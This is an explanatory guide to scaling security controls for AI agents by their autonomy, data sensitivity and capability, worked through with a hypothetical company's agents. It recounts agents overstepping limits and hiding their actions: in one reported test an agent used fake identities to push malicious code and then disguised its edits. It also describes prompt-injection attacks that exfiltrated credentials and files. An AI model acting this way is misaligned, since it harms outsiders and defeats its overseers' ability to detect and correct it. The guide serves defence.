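An attacker might also try to trigger the safeguards, for instance by planting text in many public issues so that every run ends in an alarm. Acme can limit the damage by stopping only the affected run and quarantining the issue that caused the alarm, so other agents keep working while someone investigates.

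## Matching controls to autonomy and data sensitivity

At Acme, one agent might correct typos in the public documentation while a writer checks every change, and another might merge duplicate customer records overnight with nobody watching. Using the same controls for both would either be excessive for fixing typos or risk exposing every customer's records. Acme has to choose each agent's controls based on how far the agent acts alone and how much harm misuse of its data could cause.

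### Degrees of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and names its five levels after the user's role.

| User's role | How the work is divided | At Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | A developer fixes the date bug and asks for suggestions |
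| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The developer writes a test while the agent edits the code |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks which time zone to assume |
| Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs sign-off | The agent asks only before it opens the pull request |
| Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent fixes the bug and merges the change overnight |

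The developer chooses the level of autonomy, so even a very capable model can run with its user as operator. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that does only arithmetic but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and few abilities, while another might have dozens of tools but ask before each step.

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes. A Scope 1 agent can only read. A Scope 2 agent can make changes, but a person approves every consequential one. A Scope 3 agent finishes a task on its own after a person starts it, and a Scope 4 agent also starts its own tasks.

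An agent that needs sign-off for consequential actions is at the second-highest level in Feng and colleagues' scheme but in the second-lowest scope in AWS's. The rankings differ because Feng and colleagues classify agents by who leads the work, while AWS classifies them by whether they can change anything without permission. AWS's criterion is more useful for choosing security controls, because a person who checks each change can prevent harm even if the agent planned everything.

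AWS describes an agent's permitted actions and its independence as separate dimensions, but raises both together from scope to scope, so an agent that can change many systems but needs approval each time doesn't fit neatly into any scope. AWS's public-sector blog also advises that existing network controls are sufficient for an agent that takes no action, but this is true only if those controls are already strict, since even read-only requests can leak data.

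Other frameworks use similar scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves its top level for agents that can delegate authority to other agents. Delegation deserves separate attention because a person who supervises one agent may not know what the agents it delegates to are doing.

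### Sensitivity, permissions and capability

Data sensitivity is the harm that would follow if the data an agent can read were disclosed or altered. These two harms can differ a lot. Disclosing Acme's public documentation does no harm, but a malicious change to an installation command in it could compromise every reader who copies the command. Customer records are sensitive in both respects, and a credential is as sensitive as everything it gives access to.

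The judgement of data sensitivity has to cover everything the agent can read, including data the task doesn't need. Fixing the date bug doesn't require customer records, but `customers.csv` is in the same repository, so the coding agent's data is as sensitive as that file. Moving the file out of the repository would lower the sensitivity immediately and take almost no effort.

Permissions are what the controls let an agent do, and capability is what the model can accomplish with them. Switching Acme's coding agent to a stronger model changes only its capability, and if developers stop reading its pull requests, only its autonomy changes. Adding a database tool changes the agent's permissions and probably the sensitivity of the data it can reach.

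Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would need renewal whenever the agent's model, tools or environment changed. Acme could apply the same rule internally by reviewing an agent's controls after any such change.

### The argument for scaling controls

The argument for scaling controls has three premises. Greater access raises the harm an agent could do, less review lowers the chance of stopping it, and controls have costs that low-risk work may not justify. The expected loss from one task is

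$$L = p\,(1-s)\,H$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent attempts something harmful, $s$ is the chance that a person or a control stops it, and $H$ is the harm if nothing does. A control that raises $s$ by $\Delta s$ is worth having if it costs less than $p \times \Delta s \times H$ per task.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000, and a control would stop half of the attempts that now succeed. If a bad documentation edit costs $1,000, the control is worth up to 5 cents a task. If a leak of customer records costs $1 million, it is worth up to $50 a task. A minute of a reviewer's time would cost more than 5 cents but far less than $50, so it would be too expensive for the documentation but not for the records.

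An agent with broader access can usually do more damage if it is compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The company had reviewed those privileges only once, when it deployed the agent. Which permissions an agent combines also matters. For example, an agent that can edit every customer record but can't send data anywhere could corrupt the records but not leak them.

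Greater access doesn't necessarily raise the expected loss, because $p$ may fall at the same time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Anthropic reasons that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, even as the possible damage has grown. That may be right, but $p$ is very hard to measure, and the incidents of 2026 show how easily a company can underestimate it.

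Human approval takes effort every time, but a narrow token or a short allowlist takes effort mostly at setup, so low-risk agents should have those too. Stronger preventive controls can also make a product less reliable and abnormal activity harder to detect. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from inspecting the agent's activity. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

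### Approval and approval fatigue

The premise about review is the weakest of the three, because people often approve requests without examining them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more. In Anthropic's comparison with auto mode, human testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than the 93% approval rate, which doesn't prove it alone because most requests are probably harmless.

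If real reviewers were no better than those testers, removing them would raise expected loss by only about 16%, because $s$ would fall from 0.136 to zero. A sandbox that blocked half the harmful attempts would more than offset that increase. The comparison is rough, but it suggests an operator shouldn't rely on approval prompts as the main protection for sensitive data.

Sandboxing can reduce permission prompts because the agent works freely inside a boundary and requests approval only when it needs to cross it. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't show whether sandboxing reduced harm. People may examine the remaining requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

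NVIDIA also warns that developers get into the habit of approving actions, but it still recommends asking them each time an action would break the isolation rules, such as a connection to an unlisted site. In its words, "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." A lasting approval is risky because it covers later requests that the user has never seen. For example, a developer might let Acme's agent contact a file-sharing site to download a test image. If the approval persisted, hidden text in an issue could later get the agent to upload private code to the same site without asking the developer.

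Asking for approval every time could make approval fatigue worse. To keep requests rare, NVIDIA recommends allowing routine operations in advance through narrow rules and requiring manual approval only for unexpected cases. It also recommends some rules that no approval can override, including a ban on the agent changing its own configuration files.

Reviewers also have to understand what they are approving. Many Claude Code users can judge a shell command, but an office worker using Cowork often can't, so Anthropic gives Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on the user's judgement. In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the whole task instead of each step, which works only if they notice when the agent goes off course.

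User approval doesn't help when the attacker has fooled the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary set-up work but told Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials. The employee ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the attack.

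### The six-agency guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a simpler solution would work. They also advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The agencies recommend human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, with examples including network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For egress, a practical reading is that a person approves each allowlist entry in advance and each connection outside the list. Requiring approval for every connection would stop a coding agent at almost every step, since nearly all of its work uses the network.

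The agencies advise recording the agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and comparing its reports with system logs from independent monitors. The agent should have no write access to those logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies also want alerts when an agent's actions don't match its stated intentions. These alerts could catch an agent that hides what it is doing, but not one that sincerely reports a mistaken belief, such as that a real target is simulated.

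The agencies recommend starting with little access and independence, expanding both gradually, and withdrawing them after failures. AWS similarly suggests starting in Scope 1 or 2. Neither specifies how much evidence an expansion requires, and a short run without incidents is weak evidence. After 500 tasks with no harmful action, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a year would take about 60 harmful actions a year.

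AWS's suggestions for Scope 4 include boundaries that adjust themselves, but the agencies want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. The two are compatible only if a separate system adjusts the boundaries and the agent can't influence that system.

### Should agents handle sensitive work at all?

The case for the agencies' limit is that nobody can yet measure the remaining risk well. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations and that existing tests only partly reflect real use. Detectors miss attacks, and a company can't undo a disclosure. In 2026, controls also failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more expertise in agents than most companies. The agencies present the limit as a precaution until security practices and standards mature.

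Anthropic argues that operators should limit the damage agents can do instead of avoiding all sensitive work, because operators lose more by not using agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. Containment can rely on mature technology such as virtual machines, which attackers have tested for years. The agencies' limit would also rule out many ordinary coding agents, because private source code is sensitive.

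Anthropic sells agents and benefits from their wide use, but its account includes evidence against its own position. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could get Claude Cowork to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's allowlist permitted the connection because the product can't work without Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The company notes that its custom-built components failed, while standard isolation tools held up throughout.

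The agencies' limit is the better default for an organisation that can't build and regularly test its own boundary. An organisation that can has a good case for using agents on private code, where the benefits are large and people can review the result. The case is much weaker for unattended work on customer records, because one mistake could harm many people who never agreed to the risk.

### When sensitivity changes during a task

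Acme's coding agent starts by reading a public issue, which is not sensitive, but may be reading customer records a few minutes later. A data sensitivity classification made at the start would then be out of date.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. GitLost, the attack on GitHub's agent service, needed all three.

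Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes it, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because its "change state" property also covers attacks that delete or alter data without sending any out. Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, such an agent should work under supervision, for instance with human approval. Relying on human approval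 brings back the problem of fatigue.

The Rule of Two is a good design check against prompt injection, but a diagram that Conffab describes goes too far by labeling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent that never reads untrusted text can still exceed its scope on its own and misuse private data.

Splitting a task into sessions doesn't always separate the properties either. Acme could have one session read the public issue and another edit the private code, but the first session's summary might pass an instruction hidden in the issue to the second. Anthropic warns that planted text in an agent's saved memory is reloaded whenever the agent starts, and that a main agent may trust a helper's report more than the web page it came from. Acme could reduce the risk by letting the first session pass on only fixed fields, such as a version number and an error code.

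FIDES, a research system that Microsoft published in 2025, tracks sensitivity as it changes. It attaches labels to data that record how confidential each item is and how far the system can trust it. When the agent combines several items, the result gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them:

$$c = \max_i c_i \qquad t = \min_i t_i$$

Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy, so a planted instruction can't talk its way past the check. Suppose $c$ is 0 for public data, 1 for private code and 2 for customer records, while $t$ is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted. Acme's session would develop as follows:

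| Step | $c$ | $t$ | May the agent post a public comment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the developer's request | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Read issue 42 | 0 | 0 | Only if the policy accepts untrusted input |
| Read the private code | 1 | 0 | No |
| Read `customers.csv` | 2 | 0 | No |

The policy would stop the agent from publishing the customer records, but it would also block a harmless comment such as "Fixed in version 2.3", because the agent had already read private code. FIDES reduces this problem by storing some tool results in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the labels on the model's context don't change. It can also send a narrow question about the contents to a separate, isolated model.

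The protection depends on correct labels. If someone labels `customers.csv` as ordinary code, the system will let the records go wherever code may go. Programs that the agent starts can also bypass the labels, so Acme would still need a sandbox and an egress policy. Instead of using FIDES, Acme could remove the agent's ability to post publicly as soon as it reads anything private. This is cruder but much easier to build and check.

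### Capability as a third factor

Even an agent with no sensitive data can harm outsiders, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) shows. The institute tested seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

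In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm from the attempt.

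None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against malicious hacking, and the runs were not monitored in real time. Some faulty prompts also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its scope. These conditions were unusual, so the results don't show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary products.

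Autonomy and data sensitivity are not enough to determine which controls an agent needs. The exercise would have looked low-risk if judged only by its data, because the networks were simulated. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The same permissions had become more dangerous because the models could do more with them.

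The differences between models support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions, all in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are unreliable because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The models may differ in their willingness to cross boundaries as well as in skill.

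Closing the open internet connection, which is a change in permissions, would have prevented these actions. But some work needs outside access, and a model's capability affects how dangerous that access is. Greater capability doesn't raise every risk. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. In April 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release.

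An operator should therefore reconsider outbound access whenever it adopts a stronger model or removes a safeguard. The institute now requires a positive reason to grant internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. Its security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started three days earlier.

### Controls for three agents

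The following table illustrates how these ideas could apply to three agents at Acme. It is not a tested standard, and it assumes that all three agents use a widely available model with its usual safeguards. The documentation agent drafts changes that a writer reviews. The coding agent works freely inside its sandbox, but a developer reviews its pull requests. The records agent merges duplicate customer records overnight, unattended.

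| | Public documentation, full review | Private code, partial review | Customer records, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress | Default deny; read-only access to listed public sites; writes only to a draft branch | Decrypting proxy with method and path rules; package proxy; data budget; no public comments | Only the database and an approved model service; no internet or package access |
| Credentials | Short-lived token for the draft branch | Separate token for each run, which the proxy adds outside the sandbox | Access only to the records and fields in that night's job; changes go to a staging copy |
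| Monitoring | Log of tool calls and refused connections | Operating-system events as well; checks before each push or pull request | Check before every tool call; independent database and network logs; limits on the number of changes |
| Response | Block the call and tell the writer | Block the call; cut egress and ask the developer if a program contacts an unknown server | Pause automatically, cut egress, revoke credentials and alert the person on call |

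**Egress.** The documentation agent holds no secrets, but default deny still protects outsiders from it and is easy to maintain for a short list of sites. The coding agent needs more destinations, and a leak would be permanent, so the proxy has to inspect what the agent does at each destination and limit how much data it sends. Merging records doesn't require packages or websites, so blocking both removes routes for a leak without affecting the job. That job still needs the model service, so Acme has to decide whether to let the provider receive customer records or run a model itself.

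**Credentials.** A stolen documentation token would let a thief write drafts, which the writer would probably notice. A stolen token for private code would expose the whole repository, so it is worth issuing a new one for each run and keeping it outside the sandbox. The records agent could misuse its legitimate access even if the credential is kept out of its reach. Limiting the fields reduces what it could disclose, and the staging copy lets Acme check and reverse its changes before they affect customers.

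**Monitoring.** The writer reads every documentation change, so a log is mainly useful for finding out afterward what happened. A developer who reviews a pull request doesn't see what the tests did on the network, so monitoring the coding agent requires operating-system events. Code is checked before each push because it leaves the sandbox before the developer reads it. Nobody reviews the records agent's work as it happens, so automatic checks have to cover every call. A limit on changes also catches simple mistakes, such as merging the records of thousands of customers who share a surname.

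When an alarm involves the documentation agent, blocking the one call is enough because the writer using it can deal with the rest. If a program in the coding agent's sandbox contacts an unknown server, private code may already be leaving, so cutting off the sandbox's outbound connections is worth the interruption. A developer is usually available to judge the alarm. Nobody is available at night to judge an alarm from the records agent, and a mistaken pause only delays the merge until morning, so a much weaker alarm justifies stopping it.

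The agencies' advice would rule out the records agent and probably the coding agent. If Acme went ahead with the records agent anyway, it could start with a person approving each merge and give the agent more independence as the checks proved reliable.

An agent may also need stricter controls when its capabilities change. If Acme gave the documentation agent a model with strong hacking skills and no provider safeguards, the agent's data would still be public and the writer would still review every edit. But the writer wouldn't see the agent attack somebody else's website, so Acme would need to replace live web access with saved copies of the pages and check the agent's tool calls before they ran.
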